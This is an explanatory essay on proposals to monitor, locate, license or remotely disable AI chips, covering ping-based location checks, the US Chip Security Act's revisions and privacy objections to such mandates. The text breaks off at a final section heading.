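# Privacy, centralisation and reciprocity objections to mandated monitoring of AI chips

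## How AI chips could be monitored or switched off

AI chips are processors specialised for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. Data centres link thousands of these chips together, and the processing power they supply is called compute. Compute monitoring means any arrangement that gives someone other than the user information about where AI chips are, who uses them or what they do. Remote disablement, or a "kill switch", lets an outside party stop or restrict a chip after its sale. Governments and researchers have proposed both, some to enforce export rules and some to check compliance with future treaties on AI. The party that does the checking is called the verifier, and may be a company, a regulator, a third party or an international body.

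### Why regulators look to chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard for a government to restrict because they can be copied freely, whereas chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference. It describes compute as detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power; excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips; and quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and the operations they perform. A few firms also dominate production: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication, and ASML of the Netherlands in the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

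A rule confined to high-end data-centre AI chips would not affect phones, cars or home computers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points to start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Leading models are far larger, but the trend weakens the assumption that serious training will keep happening in a few conspicuous buildings.

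Export controls are the main way governments already use this leverage. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence before a seller may ship chips above certain performance levels to certain destinations. It imposed broad restrictions on sales to China in October 2022, then tightened them a year later and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries. The rules still apply after a chip is exported, so a foreign reseller can also break US law. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, observed that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country. BIS therefore applied its rules to whole countries, including the honest buyers in them. Many monitoring proposals aim to give exporters and officials this missing information.

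### How a chip proves what it is

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the allegation that the scheme presented inspectors with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Because labels and stickers don't prove which chip is inside a server, the technical proposals rely instead on a secret that only the genuine chip holds.

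The part of the chip that protects this secret is called the root of trust. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip itself. The chip signs messages with a secret key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip.

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity or the software it is running. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip combines that number with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. Because the number changes every time, a chip can't pass by replaying an earlier response. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes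 a simpler, related check for mobile phones, in which each handset sends the network an identity number and the network rejects any handset whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. Together with attestation, it could let a firm prove to a regulator that it ran a specific safety test on a specific model without handing over the model. Ansari, citing a 2024 report, says that GPU versions do not yet cover many chips working together, which frontier training requires. According to that report, Nvidia had suggested adding such support in its next generation.

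Chip makers designed these features mainly to protect a customer's data from outsiders. When the features are used for governance, the attacker may instead be the user who owns the chip and can take it apart, as O'Gara and colleagues stress. Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs companies more than complying, and a state that tampers with its own chips leaves evidence.

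### Seven mechanisms and how ready they are

Ansari's April 2026 paper sorts 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and grades each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" ones still need engineering work but no basic research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas with no clear way to build them. Ansari based the grades on published literature, not new tests, and took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. The seven mechanisms below come up most often in the dispute over mandates and are listed roughly from least to most intrusive.

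| Mechanism | What the verifier learns | What power it gains | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips exist, who bought them, where the owners say they are | To notice a missing chip and question its owner | Near-term |
| Know-your-customer rule | Who rents chips and for what stated purpose | To have a cloud provider turn a customer away | Near-term |
| Location check | How far a chip can be from a known server | To investigate chips that cannot show they are outside a forbidden area | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
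| Workload verification | Whether chips are training a model, and possibly facts about that model | To test a developer's reports against the rules | Deployable with cooperative cloud providers; requires R&D for proofs from inside the chip |
| On-chip metering | How much computation a chip has done | To detect a breach of a compute limit | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | Little beyond the need for a new licence | To refuse renewal, after which the chip slows or stops | Requires R&D |
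| Remote disablement | Nothing by itself | To stop a chip at a moment of its choosing | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

A registry is useful only if its entries can be checked, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap way to do this. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips had gone to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. They argue that honest owners would lose little because data centres already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Re-exports are harder to cover, since the registry would then depend on resellers and foreign governments to report each transfer.

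Many users of AI chips rent time on them from a cloud provider. A know-your-customer rule requires the provider to identify these users, much as a bank must identify its account holders. A US executive order imposed such a duty for foreign customers in October 2023, and another order revoked it in January 2025. Regulation of rented chips has since returned in another form. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

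Under one proposal that Ansari describes, cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total neared a legal threshold, without reading any code or data. Providers already keep much of the necessary data for billing. A developer could evade the threshold by splitting the work among several providers, since none would know the total unless they shared their records. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and analysts at the research organisation RAND calculated that a developer could in theory have presented it as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

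### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A location check has to work even if the chip's owner tries to fake the location. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because its signals can be falsified and data-centre walls block them. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers falsified GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Ping-based location verification instead uses a server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

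Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

*D* = 200 × *T* kilometres.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal that went out and back in that time came from a chip within 800 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a round trip from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, even along a perfectly straight cable. To make that trip in 8 milliseconds, a signal would have to travel at 650 kilometres per millisecond, more than twice the speed of light in empty space, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

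A cheat can easily slow a reply by sending it on a detour or holding it back, but that only enlarges the circle. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the bound would grow to 3,000 kilometres and Shenzhen would fall inside it, so the owner could no longer use the reply to prove that the chip was not there. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that a regulator can treat a slow reply as suspicious. A faster reply would help the cheat, but physics limits how fast a signal can travel. A decoy machine in Singapore cannot answer on the chip's behalf because it lacks the secret key. It would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

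IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues both warn that private fibre lines could make a chip look closer than it is. Public internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. A private line avoids those delays, so it can fool a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays. The formula above avoids this problem because it already assumes a direct line with no waiting. Laser or radio links would be faster than fibre, but the verifier can allow for them by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. In the Singapore example, this would widen the circle to 1,200 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen.

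A strict bound causes false alarms because network routes bear little relation to geographic distance. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, nearly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. In the formula, 356 milliseconds gives a radius of 35,600 kilometres, which covers the entire planet. IAPS expects that if the formula uses the speed of light in a vacuum, chips that are where they should be might fail the check in more than half of cases. More landmarks close to the chips would help, and IAPS thinks several dozen worldwide would be enough for anti-smuggling purposes.

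The result is also coarse. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so the 8-millisecond reply could have come from either city. The method cannot locate a chip while it is in a crate or a warehouse. The limit on signal speed protects only the timing, so an owner who extracted the secret key could load it onto another device near the landmark, and an intruder who took over the landmark could report any delay.

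Sources disagree about how soon such checks could run at scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high, with a timeline of two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald put it among measures that could start within about a year. They note a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips and estimate costs of under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip firms, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, a pending US bill, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill. Foster said that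 staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do the tracking. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia's products are better evidence than the recollection. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors the condition of GPUs across data centres, became generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November the company made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates location partly from communication delays. Ansari's April grade of "near-term" now looks cautious for software checks, though routine use on cooperative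 fleets is an easier test than use on chips whose owner has paid smugglers.

### Looking at the work itself

Workload verification means checking what a chip is being used for. It can already distinguish AI training from other jobs when the user isn't hiding it, because training a large model leaves a recognisable pattern in power draw, network traffic and memory use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against a user who disguises the pattern, for instance by mixing in pointless computation. It is harder to establish facts about a model, such as whether its training data included material on building weapons. That would require proofs from a trusted execution environment, or from an add-on processor such as the proposed FlexHEG, which would check whether agreed rules were followed and report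 only the result.

On-chip metering would measure only how much computation a chip performs. A protected counter would record the number of operations, and the chip's root of trust would sign the total. A verifier could then add up the readings from a cluster and compare them with a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A meter reading reveals less than a workload check does, but metering would also cover chips in private data centres, which cloud providers' records do not.

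The H100 already records operations, memory transfers and power use. But its designers meant those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter needs new hardware. Ansari reports one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into service.

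### From expiring licences to a kill switch

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a valid licence to keep running at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a small signed file that permits a set amount of work, measured for example in clock cycles. Each file names one chip and carries a running number, so the chip can reject files that were made for another chip or have already been used. The chip also holds the issuer's public key in memory that no one can alter, which lets it detect forgeries. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops; one RAND design would cut it to 1% of its normal performance. An operator can load the next file by hand, so the chip never needs a live connection to the issuer.

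Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying licences. It is harder to build a lock that withstands attacks by the chip's owner. One design would scatter 10,000 off-switches across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for the circuitry needed to defend them against voltage tampering and similar attacks.

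CNAS supports research into offline licensing but says that it does not imply an ability to shut chips down at will, which CNAS does not advocate. Under offline licensing, an issuer in a dispute with a chip's owner can withhold the next licence, but the chip keeps working until the current one expires. Remote disablement would stop the chip immediately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version of remote disablement in which a co-processor on the chip requires ongoing signed certificates from a counterparty. How far this differs from licensing depends on how long each certificate lasts. An hour-long licence is effectively a kill switch because the issuer can stop the chip within the hour, whereas a year-long licence is closer to a subscription. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much each licence should allow.

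Ansari gives a separate political grade to only one of the seven methods, remote disablement, and that grade is the lowest on the scale. Ansari expects that many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could turn off. Proposals to require several governments to agree before anyone could turn off the chips exist only in outline.

### Monitoring and control

Sastry and colleagues distinguish visibility, or knowing who is building what, from enforcement. The distinction matters for every objection to a mandate. Registries, meters, and checks on customers, locations and workloads all supply information. If they reveal a violation, the government still has to act through ordinary means such as an investigation, a fine or a refusal to license further exports, which the owner can contest. Offline licensing and remote disablement, by contrast, build the sanction into the chip.

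An objection can therefore be strong against one kind of mechanism and nearly irrelevant to another. The fear that a verifier will learn trade secrets is a serious objection to workload verification, but it hardly applies to an offline licence, whose issuer needs to know little more than a chip's identity and that its allowance has run out. The fear that a foreign government could halt a country's data centres applies directly to remote disablement but not at all to a registry.

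Monitoring a chip is harder to separate from disabling it in practice than in principle. IAPS lists "region locking", which disables a chip that cannot verify its location, among the steps regulators could take once location checks exist. Region locking would use much of the same machinery as location checks, which could be added to existing chips through a firmware update. A buyer who accepts a chip with only a location check therefore has reason to ask who controls later updates, since one could add the ability to disable the chip.

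## The case for a mandate and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the US government to set up a reliable way to tell whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate companion bill, also called the *Chip Security Act*. The sponsors have since rewritten the legislation several times, and a version went into the final text of the annual defence bill in December 2026.

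### Smuggling and the limits of paper checks

Supporters begin with evidence that chips are evading export controls. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) write in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) that chips are indisputably reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows the exact volume. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites more than $1 billion worth of chips smuggled in three months. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster. The group also points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of Blackwell chips, an Nvidia generation that US rules have barred from China.

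Criminal cases show in more detail how smugglers work, though they cover only the schemes that investigators found. Besides the Super Micro prosecution, which involves alleged replica servers, a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert Nvidia technology to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) notes that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, the weak point was a direct customer in a friendly country, and screening at the Chinese border would not have helped.

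Supporters think these leaks matter because China has no good substitute. In an alert to its members, FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. On that forecast, 1,000 of the best American chips smuggled into China in 2027 would supply as much computing power as 17,000 of Huawei's. FDD Action also reports that Chinese technology founders describe compute, rather than money or engineers, as the main limit on their growth. McGuire favours tight controls, and his figure for 2027 is a forecast, but the argument holds as long as the gap is large.

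Existing checks depend heavily on what buyers declare and what inspectors see. A buyer can give a true address and sell the chips a month later. An inspector learns what was in the building on the day of the visit, and someone who knows the date in advance can borrow or fake the missing servers. Supporters of a mandate therefore want a check that can be repeated often and doesn't rely on the owner's word.

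Nvidia's own tracking rule for newer overseas cloud firms does part of what a mandate would do. But Nvidia chooses which customers the rule covers, can change it, and earns money on sales to a smuggler's front company just as it does on any other sale. A mandate would also cover Nvidia's competitors and back the tracking with legal penalties.

### More exports in return

Supporters also present the mandate as a way to sell more chips. If a buyer in Malaysia could show month after month that its chips had stayed there, there would be less reason to restrict it along with the rest of the country. Huizenga included this argument in an amendment filed with the US House of Representatives (2025) at the end of August. According to its findings, better detection would let more international partners receive "streamlined and larger shipments of advanced computing hardware".

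Under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, the Secretary of Commerce must require the checks but need only send Congress "any recommendations" for relaxing export rules on chips that carry them. The Secretary does not have to recommend any relaxation, and no one has to act on a recommendation. A foreign buyer would therefore have to accept monitoring before knowing whether it would get easier access. The argument for a mandate would be stronger if a clean record led automatically to a larger quota or a faster licence.

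The idea has drawn support from people who want different things from AI policy. Four Republicans and four Democrats led or originally co-sponsored the House bill, according to FDD Action's list. Outside Congress, supporters include the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI; the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank; and an author at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Firms that sell location technology signed a letter of support in June 2026, but their signatures are poor evidence that the technology is ready, because a mandate would bring them customers.

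### How the bill changed

Huizenga's bill would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the 2025 Senate bill also called for a study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Such changes could include slowing a chip down or stopping it, so at least the first version raised the possibility of remote disablement.

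Two months later the sponsors were loosening the bill. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute, doubled the deadline to a year and allowed audits or company certifications instead of pings. Later versions kept the one-year deadline but alternately increased and reduced how much had to happen on the chip.

| Version | Deadline for the main requirement | What would satisfy it | Other notable terms |
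|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Location verification on the chip | Duty to report; study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips |
| July 2025, draft substitute | One year | Audits, company certifications, pings or other mechanisms | Companies that certify must keep secure control of the chips |
| August 2025, amendment | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Findings that link verification to larger shipments |
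| March 2026, House committee | One year | Audits, pings or other mechanisms | Applies "to the maximum extent practicable"; workload verification possible later |
| June 2026, House amendment | One year | Audits, company attestations, pings or other mechanisms | Follows Commerce's own recommendations; flexibility for foreign privacy laws |

A change in the Act's wording between March and June would shift power to the Commerce Department. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would apply the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable", so a critic could argue to Congress or a court that Commerce had done less than was practicable. The June text would apply it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress, so the department would largely set the standard for judging its own rule.

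The sponsors then attached the proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators planned to add it to their version along with two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act presses US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July.

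In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He faced questions about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China and about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denied sharing sensitive information. The Business Times reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had approved the three bills before the hearing, which cleared the way for negotiators to include them in the defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a different chip measure from that year's defence bill. The prospects for chip legislation improved more because of anger at Nvidia than because of any new test of the technology.

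On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the relevant part as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on the final text. The House could vote that week, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

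### What Commerce would have to do

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June, sets out the mandate's mechanisms. The December text may differ in some details, since negotiators had months to revise the clauses. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the MATCH Act had become softer than its original version.

Under the June amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would start studying possible mechanisms on the day the Act became law. Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days of that date, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. If it used all the time allowed, it would have 60 days to turn its findings into a proposal and about three months to take comments and finish the rule, which is fast for a regulation that covers exports worldwide.

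The final rule would have to make sure that each covered chip has a "chip security mechanism", meaning some way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The amendment lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
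- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism or combination that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination.

"Attestation" here means a company's formal statement, not the signed message from a chip that engineers also call attestation. To use this option, a US company or subsidiary would have to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud provider could probably meet that test in its own data centres abroad. It could then comply without adding code to its chips, while a small foreign buyer might face audits or pings. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion.

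The mandate covers only chips and computers that are designed or marketed for data centres and already listed in certain export-control categories, plus close equivalents. It excludes ordinary processors, most networking chips and chips that stay in the United States. A destination of concern is any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that the Secretary names. The mandate applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners would therefore not be covered, including any that smugglers delivered before the mandate took effect.

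Location checks also wouldn't detect renting, because a Chinese company could use chips in Singapore over the internet while every ping correctly placed them there. The amendment's initial study covers chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", but the main requirement omits "accessed". According to McGuire, another part of the December package would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

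### What it could choose to do

Some of the most intrusive powers are optional. Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and may require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing a chip to supply the information for it. Even a rule based on audits alone could therefore lead to a worldwide register of chips and their users.

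Reporting also became optional. The 2025 House bill included a duty to notify the government of suspected diversion, whereas the June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to include one. If it did, companies would report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still outside the forbidden countries, after a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. This trigger is sensible for pings because a smuggler has no reason to let a diverted chip respond from Shenzhen, so proof of diversion could take a long time to appear. The usual sign of diversion would be a missing response, but a chip also stops responding when its owner unplugs it.

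Commerce would have to assess possible stronger measures within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. Each time, it would estimate what the measures would cost, how they would affect performance, whether they would create new vulnerabilities and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat them at scale. The Secretary could then make the chosen measures compulsory within another two years. If the law were enacted in December 2026, measures from the first assessment might not be compulsory until December 2030.

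Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, wrote about the March version in November 2026 and found these timetables much too slow. Rehman notes that the deadlines are upper limits, so outside pressure could still make Commerce act sooner. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when auditors will come can have the right servers in place by then. Nuclear inspectors value short notice for this reason. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem without another vote in Congress, because the definition doesn't stop it from requiring audits at random intervals.

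The amendment would let the Secretary waive requirements only after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient supply of foreign chips outside the rules, so complaints about cost would not be enough. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The clause seems to anticipate a market in which buyers could get plenty of unmonitored chips elsewhere.

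The amendment makes more allowance for foreign privacy law. Commerce would have to explain how its rule could work in countries that restrict data transfers abroad or protect personal data, and offer flexibility where those laws call for a different approach. For later enhancements, Commerce would also have to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". For the first round of mechanisms, the amendment provides only that consultation with industry and outside experts should keep the requirements in line with good security and privacy practice.

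### The kill-switch clause

The June amendment says the section should not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is its only mention of kill switches. Geofencing here would mean that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. The amendment says the same about location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and about requirements that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

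This is weaker than a ban, because the clause establishes only that this section does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, not that the Secretary may not require one. If a later Secretary tried to make exporters fit remote disablement as an "enhanced" mechanism, a company could sue, arguing that Congress had plainly meant to keep kill switches out. The government could reply that the clause covers only what the Act directs the Secretary to do, not what it permits, and that the enhancement power is a permission. It could also look for authority in the older export-control law, because the same list disclaims any limit on the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The clause also does not stop a manufacturer from choosing to add a kill switch.

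The sponsors have moved away from disablement, which offers buyers some comfort. The June version drops the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips and no longer mentions workload verification. It keeps a study of methods to prevent tampering, along with "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate against unauthorised use, a phrase broad enough to bring both ideas back. A firm promise to buyers would need an explicit prohibition.

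The bar on directing hardware changes spares chip designers a redesign and allows Commerce to act within a year. But it also means that the ping option would rely on software and firmware, which a determined owner can attack more easily than purpose-built hardware. The sponsors chose a weaker check that could be introduced sooner.

### Could the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's phrase "potentially infeasible" conflicts with what Foster said in November about his private conversations with Nvidia. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled that Nvidia representatives working on the technical questions had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". By his account, Nvidia acknowledged more in private than it has in public.

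Foster wants his bill to pass, and the association speaks for companies that would have to carry it out, so both have an interest. Foster trained as a physicist and sits on the House science committee, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood a basic technical answer. But an informal remark doesn't settle much. An engineer can truthfully say that a chip can answer a ping and still have no view on how often legitimate chips would fail the test or whether smugglers could beat it. Even if Nvidia could do something, a smaller chip designer might not be able to do it within a year.

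The June text makes this dispute over feasibility less important. Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and it could accept audits instead of pings. The industry would have to argue that no form of tracking was feasible, even counting servers in person. That is hard to believe, particularly now that Nvidia runs location software on a large fleet. The stronger objections concern the consequences of tracking. Nvidia publicly argues that required mechanisms would make chips less secure, and industry groups warn that foreign customers would lose trust in American products.

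### What tracking would achieve, and at what cost

CSET's report is the most useful evidence on this point because it supports location verification only with reservations. It assesses each method for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and finds ping-based location verification and physical inspections the most feasible. It rates pings as more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and more robust than inventory-management tools, video inspections and inspections by mail.

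Several of the alternatives did badly because of clear limitations. An inventory tool records only what the owner enters. A video can show a convincing server without showing whether the chip inside is genuine. Mail-in inspection, as in Avellar and Grunewald's embassy proposal, tests the chip itself, but it covers only a small sample, and the owner has to take a working chip out of service each time.

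CSET's preferred system combines the two strongest methods. A central ping service would monitor all the chips, and inspectors would visit the places where something looked wrong. Pings would cost less than inspections for the same coverage, and this cost advantage would grow as exporters shipped more chips. Inspections would still be necessary because a failed ping shows that something has changed but not what.

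Suppose, for illustration, that the system covers one million exported chips, and each month 1% fail the check for innocent reasons such as a network fault or a server awaiting repair. Suppose also that smugglers have taken 2,000 chips and that all of these fail. Officials would receive about 12,000 alerts, of which one in six would be genuine. They could reduce the number by grouping alerts from the same building and waiting a few days for faults to clear. But if 10% of chips failed for innocent reasons, only about one alert in fifty would be genuine, and the system would be of little use without a large staff to sort through the alerts.

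CSET expects location verification to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling harder, which are more modest aims than stopping it. A lead might arrive after the chips had crossed the border, but investigators would know from it which buyer to question and which orders to hold back. Smugglers would have to defeat the check or give up a front company each time they used one. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen warn that the method has significant shortcomings, which limit its net value and have received too little attention.

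CSET describes the expense as "a feasible but non-trivial cost". Avellar and Grunewald estimate that landmark servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the $1 billion of chips smuggled in a single quarter. But companies would also have to keep records and investigate failed checks, and the government would need inspectors. BIS could have the servers and still lack the staff to follow up on the results.

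If regulators decide to go ahead, CSET advises them to start flexibly by letting each responsible company choose its own method. After a trial period, BIS could either impose the best one or leave the choice open. The June amendment's menu of mechanisms fits this advice fairly well, but the amendment is less clear about who must report a problem. Exported chips can pass through several owners, and if each were responsible only while it owned them, a dishonest owner could stop reporting. CSET would therefore make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, whoever owns it. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, although CSET would have an independent operator run the servers. The amendment leaves Commerce to decide who is responsible, after asking the public whom the rule should cover and how those companies should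 share the information.

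## What monitoring reveals about users and firms

Whoever tracks every exported chip also learns how many chips each company has and roughly where they are. The privacy objection to compute monitoring is that a mandate forces users to give such information to people they did not choose, who may leak it or use it for another purpose. Supporters of compute governance share this worry. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) warns that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments, and adds that "some things are better ungoverned".

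### Personal, commercial and state secrets

The objection covers personal data, commercial secrets and state secrets, and monitoring threatens them to very different degrees.

Personal data belong to the people whose information passes through a chip, such as a chatbot user or a patient whose scan an AI model analyses. Most chip monitoring does not involve these data. For example, a power reading from a server with a million chatbot users shows how busy the server is but not what anyone typed. Personal data are at risk mainly when a rule requires customers to identify themselves, or when a verifier inspects a customer's code and data.

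Sastry and colleagues argue that any record of computation might reveal something private, because people now conduct much of their working, political and medical lives through computers. They would therefore confine monitoring to industrial-scale AI. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would have cost at least $100 million in rented computing, far beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory. They acknowledge the objection that a fixed threshold will cover more of the industry as compute use grows.

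Commercial secrets are more exposed. AI developers increasingly hide how much compute they used to train their flagship models, and only a few of their employees know some of the details that regulators want. A competitor that learned the compute figure would know roughly how much it had to spend to catch up. Cloud providers also say little about the location and capacity of their largest data centres, partly to protect them from attack. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaks could make rival developers trust each other less and race harder, which would undercut one of the reasons for regulating compute.

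Monitoring could also expose state secrets to the verifier itself. A foreign defence ministry that bought monitored American chips could reveal to the US government how much computing power it had and roughly where. Many such sites have no outside network connection, so they could not answer pings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, points out that they could comply through on-site audits or a US company's certification instead. That removes the need for a connection but makes secrecy harder to keep, because an auditor counting servers in a military data centre would learn far more than pings from a landmark server several hundred kilometres away would reveal.

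### What each record exposes

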